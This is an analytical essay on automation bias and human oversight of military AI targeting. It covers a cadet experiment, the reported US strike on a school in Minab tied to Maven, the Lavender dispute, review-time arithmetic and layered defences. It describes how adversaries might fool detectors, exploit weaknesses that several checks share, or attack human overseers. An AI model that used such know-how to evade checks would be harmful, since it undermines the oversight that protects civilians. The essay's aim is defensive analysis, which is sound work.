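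Kahn and colleagues also made this second calculation, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Wrong advice misled cadets 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, the 229 counted as aversion would be nearly 90% of them. Cadets are unlikely to have rejected correct advice that often. Many had probably already given the right answer, so the AI agreed with them and they had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 trials in total, close to the 516 analysed, so the count seems to include trials in which the cadet and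 the AI agreed.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own first answers. If the measure also counts agreement, it provides little evidence of how common algorithm aversion is and cannot support their finding that aversion is more common than automation bias.

### How far the cadet result extends

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but the reason for it is unclear. Cadets scored 77% in practice and civilians 52%, so cadets had more reason to trust their own judgement. The adjusted analysis controlled for practice scores but not for nationality, although the civilians came from nine countries. The analysis also showed no significant effect of AI background after controlling for group (cadet or civilian). The difference may be due to West Point's training or to how the academy selects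 its students.

The two surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the task, but attitudes to AI advice may have changed between the surveys.

The task differed from military work in ways that could have made automation bias look rarer than it is. Every participant committed to an answer before the advice appeared, whereas an analyst using a detector sees its yellow box first. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to act after the software failed to report something it should have. No enemy had tried to make the wrong advice persuasive. The cadets were students earning very little course credit, with no lives at stake, and they had not been working night shifts for weeks.

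Higher stakes may push people towards algorithm aversion instead. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This caution may be sensible, since a mistaken strike on a crowded street does more harm than a wrong answer in an aircraft quiz. However, people who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than they would be at work.

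The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports on simulations in which participants had to decide whether to use lethal force. The results suggest that people may sometimes give a tool's data no thought at all, although most researchers assume that they give it at least some.

### When an attack makes the advice worse

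The adjusted rates make it possible to estimate how many of an AI's mistakes would get past its operator. If w is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, and f is the share of wrong recommendations that lead a person to change his answer, then

errors introduced by the advice = w × f

Suppose the AI is normally wrong in 5% of cases and an adversarial attack raises this to 40%.

| | Cadets (f = 8.3%) | Civilians (f = 18.2%) |
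|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 5% of cases | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| AI wrong in 40% of cases | 3.3% | 7.3% |

In 1,000 identifications, the attack would raise the number of errors introduced by the advice from about 4 to 33 for cadets, and from 9 to 73 for civilians. Because the adjusted rates are uncertain, the number under attack could range from 18 to 48 for cadets and from 60 to 85 for civilians.

Protecting the tool reduces these errors more than using better operators does. Replacing civilians with cadets cuts the errors by slightly more than half, while keeping the AI's error rate at 5% instead of 40% cuts them by seven eighths, whoever operates it. Cadets using the attacked tool would make more than three times as many of these errors as civilians using the tool in its normal state. This supports the argument in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn,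 2025) that placing a human in the loop can create a false sense of security.

The calculation excludes cases where the person and the AI independently make the same mistake, since the advice then changes nothing. It also excludes errors of omission, so it does not apply to hiding attacks.

More importantly, it assumes that trust stays the same as the AI gets worse. In the experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time, and participants received no feedback in the scored rounds. People may trust a tool much more if it has been right 95% of the time for months. If f had risen to 25% by the time the attack began, the advice would introduce errors in 10% of cases instead of 3.3%.

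Once operators notice the attack, they may stop trusting the tool, which can also cause errors. Suppose f falls from 8.3% to 2%. In 1,000 cases under attack, the advice would then introduce 8 errors instead of 33, or 25 fewer. But the AI is still right in 600 cases, and the operators' first answer might be wrong in 100 of those. If they used to accept 70 of these corrections and now accept only 10, they make 60 more errors. Their distrust has then added 35 errors overall, so an enemy could gain more by discrediting a tool than by deceiving its users.

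The value of f also depends on how the enemy attacks, since a good decoy would probably fool an operator more often than a printed sheet would.

### Why reliable tools weaken vigilance

Improving a tool's accuracy can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

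Suppose an analyst takes one minute to check each result. If the tool is wrong in 1 case out of 20, he finds an error every 20 minutes on average and can see that his work is useful. If it is wrong in 1 case out of 500, he finds one about every eight hours. He may finish a shift without correcting anything, while other tasks pile up. Checking less carefully is a natural response, and on most days it does no harm.

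Even people who know the risk can rely too much on automation. Jon McNeill, then the president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driving software in 2016. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote an email in which he admitted that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and that he knew this was not a recommended use. They also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system tended to carry their trust over to other systems. Soldiers used to good commercial AI might similarly expect too much of a military tool.

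Expertise only partly protects people from relying too much on AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading breast scans.

Relying on a machine can still be the right choice. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer controls the aircraft more safely. But a catapult launch is much the same each time, and no enemy is trying to change how the computer behaves. An attack on a detector can make months of good results a poor guide to the next result, and the analyst has no way to tell that anything has changed.

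### Remedies and what they achieve

Researchers have measured the effects of some remedies better than others, and no result comes from a test against a real enemy.

| Remedy | What researchers found | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | No direct comparison, because everyone in the two aircraft experiments judged first | How much worse people do when they see the advice first |
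| Training about automation bias | Fewer errors of commission, but no fewer errors of omission | Whether it helps when an enemy chooses the errors |
| Seeded errors | Indirect support, because people made fewer errors with tools of varying accuracy | Whether planting errors has the same effect |
| Saying how well tested the tool is | Cadets changed 8.5% of answers for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one in testing; civilians changed 11.7% and 11.4% | Whether this improves decisions |
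| Showing the reasons for the advice | Less algorithm aversion among Israeli personnel | Whether people also accept more wrong advice |

An analyst who judges each picture before seeing the software's label can compare the two answers. If he spends five seconds recording his view of each picture, 189 flagged pictures take about 16 minutes longer. But if he sees only pictures that the software flagged, he already knows that it found something in each one. To prevent this, a force would have to mix in pictures that the software did not flag.

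The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, whose work provides the evidence on training, also found that teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation failed to report. A second analyst may therefore be little help against a hiding attack if both analysts assume nothing is wrong when the software reports nothing. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest training against automation bias could be effective for military personnel. That is a reasonable hope, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

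A force could also train analysts on a tool's known failures by having them practise on pictures in which the detector missed vehicles. None of these experiments tested such training. A force that tries it should check whether analysts start to reject correct results, as some of the breast-imaging specialists did with real scans.

Seeded errors are mistakes that supervisors add to the tool's output to see whether analysts catch them. They make checking feel worthwhile because analysts find errors more often. If a tool is wrong in 1 case out of 500 and supervisors add an error to 1 in every 50 results, an analyst who checks one result a minute will find an error about every 45 minutes instead of every eight hours. The seeded errors should include launchers that supervisors have set the software to ignore, because training did not reduce errors of omission, in which people miss something the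 tool fails to flag.

Seeding also lets a force measure f for its own staff. If analysts accept 16 of 200 planted errors, their rate is 8%, give or take about four percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether a unit performs more like the cadets or the civilians. The software must remove each planted error as soon as the analyst has answered, or those 16 false targets could reach a unit that is ready to fire. Too many planted errors could also make analysts distrust a good tool.

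Displays of uncertainty are useful only if they are accurate. The cadets relied more on the adviser when it was described as well tested, which looks sensible. This brought no benefit, because Kahn and colleagues chose at random whether the advice was right under either description. The same could happen in war if a tool passed its tests before the enemy found a way to fool it. Confidence scores can also mislead, because an attack can make a detector give a wrong answer with a high score. A record of the tool's recent errors in similar conditions would be more useful, as long as someone keeps checking its results against other evidence.

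More warnings are not necessarily better. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla added more prominent warnings to two million cars, and the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the update four months later. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, and that the best designs prompt users to check the answer for themselves. A targeting tool could do this by requiring the analyst to mark the feature that identifies the launcher before he can confirm it.

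## Speed, volume and missing context in targeting

An analyst can mark the feature that identifies a launcher only if he has time to look and knows enough about the place to interpret what he sees. Analysts had little time or local knowledge at the start of the US war with Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and two of their missiles struck a primary school that day, 28 February 2026.

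### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

Official statements about AI in the war are short and general. In the fullest, which appears in a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, the Pentagon maintains that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The statement does not define a critical operational decision, so it is unclear whether adding a site to a list of recommended targets counts as one. The Pentagon has mostly given totals rather than rates. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a summary of an Atlantic article on the Russian regional site 72news.ru, gives the Pentagon's count as 13,000 targets in the first weeks, which would be about 460 a day over four weeks.

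Unnamed officials have given more detail, mainly in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation republished by the Los Angeles Times that draws on people involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry. They say Maven sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. Staff loaded possible targets into it, and its recommendations for the first day included the site of the school. In past wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each one served the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. This figure covers preparing the lists, so it does not show how long anyone spent approving a strike.

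Much less is public about Claude, Anthropic's language model. NDTV reports that Anthropic supplies its AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, "including for use in Iran operations", but does not describe what the tools did there. Palantir, which makes Maven, announced in November 2024 that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude within its software on secret-level systems, for purposes such as finding patterns in large amounts of data and reviewing documents. Claude may well have sorted and summarised intelligence for the Iran operations, but an announcement of intended uses is weak evidence of how staff used it more than a year later, and it does not establish whether Claude picked targets.

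### The strike on the school

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and its grounds. Counts of the dead differ. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

| Who gave the count | Dead | Children among them |
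|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab, early April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Iranian state media | At least 182, counting only children and teachers | At least 168 |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| The Atlantic, November | More than 170 | Not given |

*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), from the anti-war site Antiwar.com, reports the prosecutor's count, which is the most detailed. Besides the pupils, that count includes 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of them, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The Amnesty and state-media figures come from Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Livingstone's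 report gives 168 as the total, while the state-media count gives it as the number of children, so one of these sources may have confused the two figures.

The US has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, so it has not said who approved it. The Los Angeles Times reports that in September UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. In their view, the US had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon began its own full inquiry in March. In October The Straits Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the findings until after the November midterms, although officials described the inquiry as all but complete. The Pentagon said it was still investigating, and as of 22 November,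 according to 72news.ru, it had not given a cause. The account of the cause below therefore rests largely on leaks.

### An old record and two warnings

The school building had once belonged to the base. Straight Arrow News reports that satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The US military's main targeting database still classified the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026.

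The Los Angeles Times reported that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to that database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that people reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the main record.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. Imagery that old would date from about 2019, which is hard to reconcile with commercial images that already showed the playground in 2018. The officials' imagery may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the markings. Or perhaps it showed the building clearly and nobody asked what the building was for.

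According to Straight Arrow News, CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review. Three unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of them said commanders did this for "expediency" while rushing to build target lists, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

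CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts can both be true, but they suggest different remedies. The 2019 note described what had changed at the site, so connecting the two systems might have shown planners the correction. A flag on an old record only prompts a commander to check it. If commanders overrode such flags to save time, a better-connected database might have made no difference, and the force would have needed a rule against approving old records before someone had checked them. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Much of the other coverage, including the Free Press Journal and Zee News articles, repeats Bloomberg's investigation rather than independently confirming it.

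### What part AI played

According to The Straits Times, the Pentagon's investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Only the Los Angeles Times gives a specific explanation, which is that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence about possible targets. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News also reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school.

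If the officials are right, staff took the lack of a warning in Maven as a sign that the record was sound. This is a form of automation bias, and better software performance would not have prevented it, because the staff were relying on a check that Palantir denies having promised. CNN's sources, however, describe warnings that did exist in the Pentagon's targeting systems. The flags may have stayed in the older databases without appearing on the screens that planners used, or planners may have seen them and carried on. The leaks do not show which of these happened, and the right fix depends on it.

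Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but the account gives no numbers. Such software can find contradictions only within the information it holds. If the 2019 note had stayed in its separate system, a record that listed the school as a military building might have agreed with everything else in Maven.

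Some targeting experts cited by NDTV would automatically compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would add information from outside the military's records and might have helped at Minab, where the school operated openly. But an enemy could add a false school to a public map to protect a real headquarters, so a mismatch should lead to another look at the site rather than its automatic removal from the target list.

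The school site at Minab also had no review from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, according to the Los Angeles Times, partly because the teams had been cut and partly because Central Command chose not to involve them in planning. The Pentagon had built up these teams after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Their work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and looking for lower-risk ways to strike it. Hegseth cut them by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Their reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site. Still, a specialist whose job is to find out which civilians are near a target is more likely to ask about a playground than someone checking how the target fits the plan of attack.

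### Accurate data, wrong place

At Minab, a detector given a recent image could have correctly identified a two-storey building at the listed coordinates, next to a naval base. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an enemy broke into the network or altered the record.

| Question | What planners could have concluded | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a building at these coordinates? | Yes | Yes |
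| Is the record the one that US staff entered? | Yes | Apparently |
| Does the building belong to the base? | Yes | It did in 2013, but not by 2017 |
| What do people use it for? | Military purposes | No |

A commander can answer the first question with computer vision and the second with a digital signature, but neither shows what people use a building for. From above, a school, a clinic and a barracks may all be plain two-storey blocks that differ in who enters them each morning. Some evidence at Minab was visible from above, but a planner had to open a recent image and ask what the building was used for.

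The US government did have an expert who had noticed the change. Expert supervision can protect against a misreading of context only if the expert's knowledge reaches the person who approves the strike. Dividing information between protected systems can prevent that, just as a slow import process can leave a closed network with stale data.

Old records also fail without giving any sign of it. Suppose that 1 listed military site in 200 changes to civilian use each year. If planners last checked 1,000 sites nine years ago, the expected number that have changed is

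1,000 × (1 − 0.995⁹) ≈ 44

If planners had checked them all a year ago, the number would be about five. The 44 would look the same as the other 956 in the database, and a decision-support system might rank some of them highly because a headquarters is an important target.

An enemy who knows that his opponent works from old target lists can move his staff out of a listed headquarters and let civilians use it, so that a strike wastes a missile and causes public outrage. There is no sign that Iran did this at Minab. However, Amnesty, which called the US strike unlawful, also urged Iran to move civilians away from military installations where feasible.

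### The dispute over Lavender

The Israeli army's Lavender system raises a similar problem with people instead of buildings. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the report, the army did this although it knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

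The army denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides contradict each other on whether the software made predictions, but their accounts of the review could both be partly true, because staff under pressure can end up only glancing at targets the rules require them to examine. Records of how long analysts spent on each target would help to show how thorough the review was, but the army does not appear to have released any.

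In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that Lavender gave each person a percentage score for how likely he was to belong to a militant group. Someone then had to decide what score was high enough. A source in Abraham's first report had already said that the number of people marked depended on where the army set that threshold. Abraham also reported that the army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked several hundred cases and found the system right in 90% of them. If that account is correct, commanders accepted about one wrong name in ten before any reviewer opened a file.

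The standard a reviewer applies can matter more than the time spent on each check. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fifth of the people a system wrongly marks as targets are women, and that a 20-second check removes all the women but nobody else. Four-fifths of the wrongly marked people would still be on the list.

| | High bar | Low bar |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Militants among them | 1,900 | 3,500 |
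| Others among them | 100 | 1,500 |
| Others left after the check | 80 | 1,200 |

Lowering the score threshold adds 1,400 people who are not militants, and the quick check then removes 300 of the 1,500. A longer review would remove more only if the analyst had evidence from outside the phone records or reports used to produce the score, because rereading those for ten minutes would mostly lead to the same answer.

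### How many minutes a review can take

The time available for each review depends on the number of nominations, meaning targets that staff or software propose, and the number of reviewers at work. If a force staffs p review posts around the clock and receives n nominations a day, then

minutes per nomination = 1,440 × p / n

Five posts staffed around the clock allow at most 7.2 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations a day, and that assumes no time is lost to breaks, handovers or computer faults. Staffing the five posts in eight-hour shifts already requires 15 people a day.

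| Arrangement | Minutes for each nomination |
|---|---|
| Five posts, one reviewer for each nomination | 7.2 |
| Five posts, two reviewers for each nomination | 3.6 |
| Five posts, with 500 nominations arriving in four hours | 2.4 during those hours |
| Five posts, with 45 minutes reserved for each of 100 difficult cases | 3.0 for the other 900 |
| Ten posts, one reviewer for each nomination | 14.4 |

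In seven minutes, a reviewer could read a record, check its date and compare it with a recent picture if the picture was already on the screen. The reviewer would struggle to search a second database, find a specialist on the region and wait for an answer. Seven minutes might therefore be plenty of time to check a tank in open desert but far too little for a building in a town. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 1,000 nominations in about five and a half hours.

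These are not estimates of how the US worked in Iran. The figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first day is for strikes, not nominations, and staff had prepared the targets beforehand. The number of people who reviewed them is not public.

Reserving more time for difficult cases helps only if someone can tell which cases are difficult. Software that looked for contradictions might not have picked out the school, because the contradicting note was elsewhere. A simpler rule could use dates, for example by requiring a 45-minute review of any building that nobody had checked in the past year. But if 600 of the 1,000 nominations met that description, their reviews would take 27,000 minutes, and the five posts have only 7,200. The commander would then have to find about 14 more posts for those cases alone, strike fewer targets or ignore the rule. CNN's sources describe commanders at the start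 of the Iran war doing something like ignoring such a rule.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules sets a minimum time for review. US Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", so whether a 20-second approval is enough depends on the target and on what the officer already knew. The directive does not generally require a human in the loop. The Pentagon's assurance that there always is one therefore goes further than its own policy, and later leaders could withdraw it without violating that policy.

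The military's targeting doctrine, its official procedure for deciding what to fire at, may be moving in the other direction. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg reviewed a copy, according to its report republished by NDTV. The document describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop, and says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

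This passage describes a possible future and does not by itself authorise such weapons. The document also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced its investigation into Minab. A spokesperson said the changes came from a years-long process, so it is unclear whether they reflect anything learned in Iran.

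The Pentagon is reorganising for more autonomous warfare. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to prepare for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, under a plan called Project Agincourt. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the order as dealing with investment, purchasing and organisation. The command is still only a proposal.

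The UK's rules are broader. JSP 936, a November 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, applies to defence AI in general, including decision-support software. It requires defence organisations to assess ethical risks and to make senior officers responsible for the AI they use. It builds on a 2022 policy that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording at least draws attention to context, but like the American phrase, it leaves the force itself to judge what is appropriate.

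The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, comes closest to addressing the problem at Minab. It calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they can consider context in their judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. If the leaked account is right, staff who expected Maven to detect stale records evidently did not understand its limits. But the declaration is not legally binding and includes no way to enforce it.

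States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A UN transcript records that an expert group adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the conference gave experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

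The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for a binding treaty, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed it, and any member can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker text to American and Russian opposition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that states had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants the rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

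Even a strict treaty of this kind might not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but the available accounts of the strike describe software that recommended a target and people who approved it.

### Speed, and what an approval proves

The military case for speed is strongest when targets move. A launcher that will leave in ten minutes may fire on a city or a base from its next position, so a slow review can also lead to deaths. In the revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and to compare data from several platforms to confirm what one has found. If software does in minutes what used to take staff hours, a commander could in principle use the time saved for harder questions. Slower forces may also lose to an enemy who accepts more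 risk, which is why the doctrine cites adversaries' progress in AI as a reason for greater autonomy.

The school in Minab was a fixed building that had been in American records for years, so nobody had to identify it in ten minutes. Planners were in a hurry because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That required many strikes at once, including on fixed sites, but planners could have checked those sites before the last days of February. According to the Los Angeles Times, the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack compressed the time for finalising targets. AI let planners prepare a much longer list in that time, and the leaked accounts suggest that the force used the added capacity to strike more targets rather than to check them more thoroughly.

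Critics of the Pentagon's position generally do not dispute that people approve strikes. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Campaigners make a related distinction when they ask for "meaningful human control" instead of "appropriate levels of human judgment". An officer who approves 1,000 targets without time to investigate any of them has formal authority over each strike, but his approval adds little information about whether the targets are lawful.

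Supporters of the current arrangement can answer that a commander does not have to repeat the work of analysts, lawyers and imagery experts, and has always relied on them to do it. This is a fair reply as long as they have done it. At Minab, if the leaks are accurate, the final approval depended on earlier checks that nobody had made: the analyst's note did not reach the targeting database, the civilian-harm team did not look at the site, and some staff assumed that Maven was checking for stale data.

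A force's records could help to show whether it has real control. They could show how old the intelligence was when an officer approved each target, how long the officer spent on it, what the officer opened besides the recommendation and how often the officer refused. A low refusal rate proves little by itself, because it could mean that the list was good or that nobody examined it. If officers approved records marked as outdated without further checks, that would be much stronger evidence that approval was a formality. The Pentagon's unpublished report on Minab may contain this information. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release.

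## Combining the defences and testing them together

If the leaked accounts of the Minab strike are right, several safeguards failed together, and haste weakened more than one of them. A force that combines defences therefore needs to know how often they would fail together.

### Why three checks can be little better than one

Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three checks share, so that these attacks always get through. If c is the share of such attacks, and q is the share of the other attacks that each check misses, then

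attacks that get past all three = c + (1 − c) × q³ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

About 51 of 1,000 attacks get through instead of 1. If the 10% for each check already includes the shared weakness, about 50 get through.

| Change to the three checks | Attacks that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.1% |
| Add a fourth check with the same weakness | 5.0% |
| Halve q, from 10% to 5% | 5.0% |
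| Halve c, from 5% to 2.5% | 2.6% |

When checks share a weakness, money spent on more or better checks of the same kind is mostly wasted. The 5% figure is also more realistic for accidents than for deliberate attacks. An enemy who discovers the shared weakness will exploit it as often as possible, and if half of the attacks do so, that half will get through.

One reason checks fail together is that they share a sensor. If two detectors and an analyst all use the same drone video, a good plywood decoy of a launcher can fool all three. A shared database has the same effect. At Minab, later reviewers apparently relied on the same record that had put the school on the list.

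A third common cause is a reviewer who sees only what the model has selected. In October 2026 DARPA demonstrated four driverless vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, that searched for targets by themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reported that a person had to approve every shot. According to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, the operator received each detection as a cropped image of what the robot had seen. The operator would therefore receive no image of a target that the software missed. Neither report mentions whether the operator could also open the full video.

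A force can find many common causes of failure on paper if its engineers assume that each component in turn is wrong and list the checks that would still detect the error. Besides the model, they should include the sensors, data links and development process around it, because any of these can feed several checks at once. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer in charge of DARPA's programme for testing such systems, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that security work has focused too much on the model and neglected these other parts.

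### One nomination from a drone

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a barn, and a force has to decide whether to nominate the truck as a target. The table sets out a six-step design for making that decision. Earlier experiments or guidance support each step to some degree, but nobody appears to have tested all six together.

| Step | Deliberate manipulation | Faulty training data | Misread context |
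|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated feed | Stops forged and altered video | No effect | Shows when the drone recorded the picture, but little else |
| Hardened detector | Weakens patches and faint edits | Little effect, and may lower accuracy on ordinary pictures | No effect |
| Second sensor with its own detector | Catches patches that work on only one sensor | Catches gaps that the two training sets do not share | Little effect |
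| Human judgement before the AI's answer appears | Catches visible tricks, but not the best decoys | Catches vehicles that the detector mislabels | Reduces this risk most, if the analyst has other sources |
| Random checks of unflagged images | Reveal hiding attacks | Reveal vehicles and weather that the detector handles badly | Little effect |
| Restricted output | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, but may leave out important details |

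The ground station first confirms that the video came from the drone and that nobody has changed it. The hardened detector then marks a military truck, and a radar on a second aircraft detects a large metal vehicle in the same place. Both detections are correct, but neither shows what the truck is for.

Meanwhile, the software puts the full frame into an analyst's queue without the detector's box or score. The queue also contains frames in which the detector found nothing. The analyst records a military truck with its rear doors open and two people carrying a third. He then looks up the barn in a register that medical and civil-affairs staff maintain separately from the targeting database, and finds that it became an aid station yesterday. The software shows him the detector's label only after he has done this. The label matches what he recorded about the truck, but he rejects the nomination.

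If he had approved it, the output rules would have sent a short, fixed message to one targeting cell and to no weapon. The message would have included the current use of nearby buildings and the date someone last checked it.

The six steps need a lenient rule for choosing what an analyst looks at and a strict rule for choosing what to act on. An analyst should look at a frame if either sensor reports something or a random check selects it. A nomination should go forward only if the analyst agrees and a source outside the drone supports his judgement.

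Strictness has a price, because every check that can reject a nomination will sometimes reject a good one. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of real targets, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they reject

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The extra steps also take time. A commander might skip the second sensor if a launcher is about to leave, but he should know which protection he is giving up.

The checks in this design still share some causes of failure. If the radar flew on the same drone as the camera, a false navigation signal could shift the position in both reports. If the register of aid stations were out of date, the analyst and the targeting cell would make the same mistake. A force cannot remove every shared component, but it can avoid counting two checks as separate when they depend on the same component.

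### Protecting the supervisor

The design relies heavily on the analyst, which gives an enemy a reason to interfere with him or his equipment. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that human oversight creates new places where an enemy could attack. The team, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg, mapped the information that passes between an AI system, its users, the overseers, the overseers' own software and their superiors. It then looked for weak points with a standard computer-security checklist.

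Ditz and colleagues start from four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier research. Overseers must have enough knowledge of the system and of the consequences of intervening, the power to change what the system does, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. All four are necessary. For example, an expert who spots an error can't prevent harm if the order to stop never reaches the system.

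They recommend six measures: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency, training and red-teaming. They match the measures to types of threat, and separately list the conditions that each threat endangers. Combining the two lists gives a set of measures for each condition.

| Condition | What it means for the drone analyst | Measures that protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | He knows where the detector fails and receives accurate data | An inventory of the system's components and training data; red-team tests; network monitoring that keeps his software available |
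| Power to intervene | A nomination stops when he holds it | Network management and intrusion detection; red-team tests of his ability to intervene |
| Self-control | He makes his own decisions, and nobody else can act in his name | Encrypted connections; intrusion detection; training in recognising manipulation; a procedure for reporting threats |
| Right intentions | He wants to find errors | Anti-bribery training; clear rules on conflicts of interest; compulsory disclosure; red-team tests |

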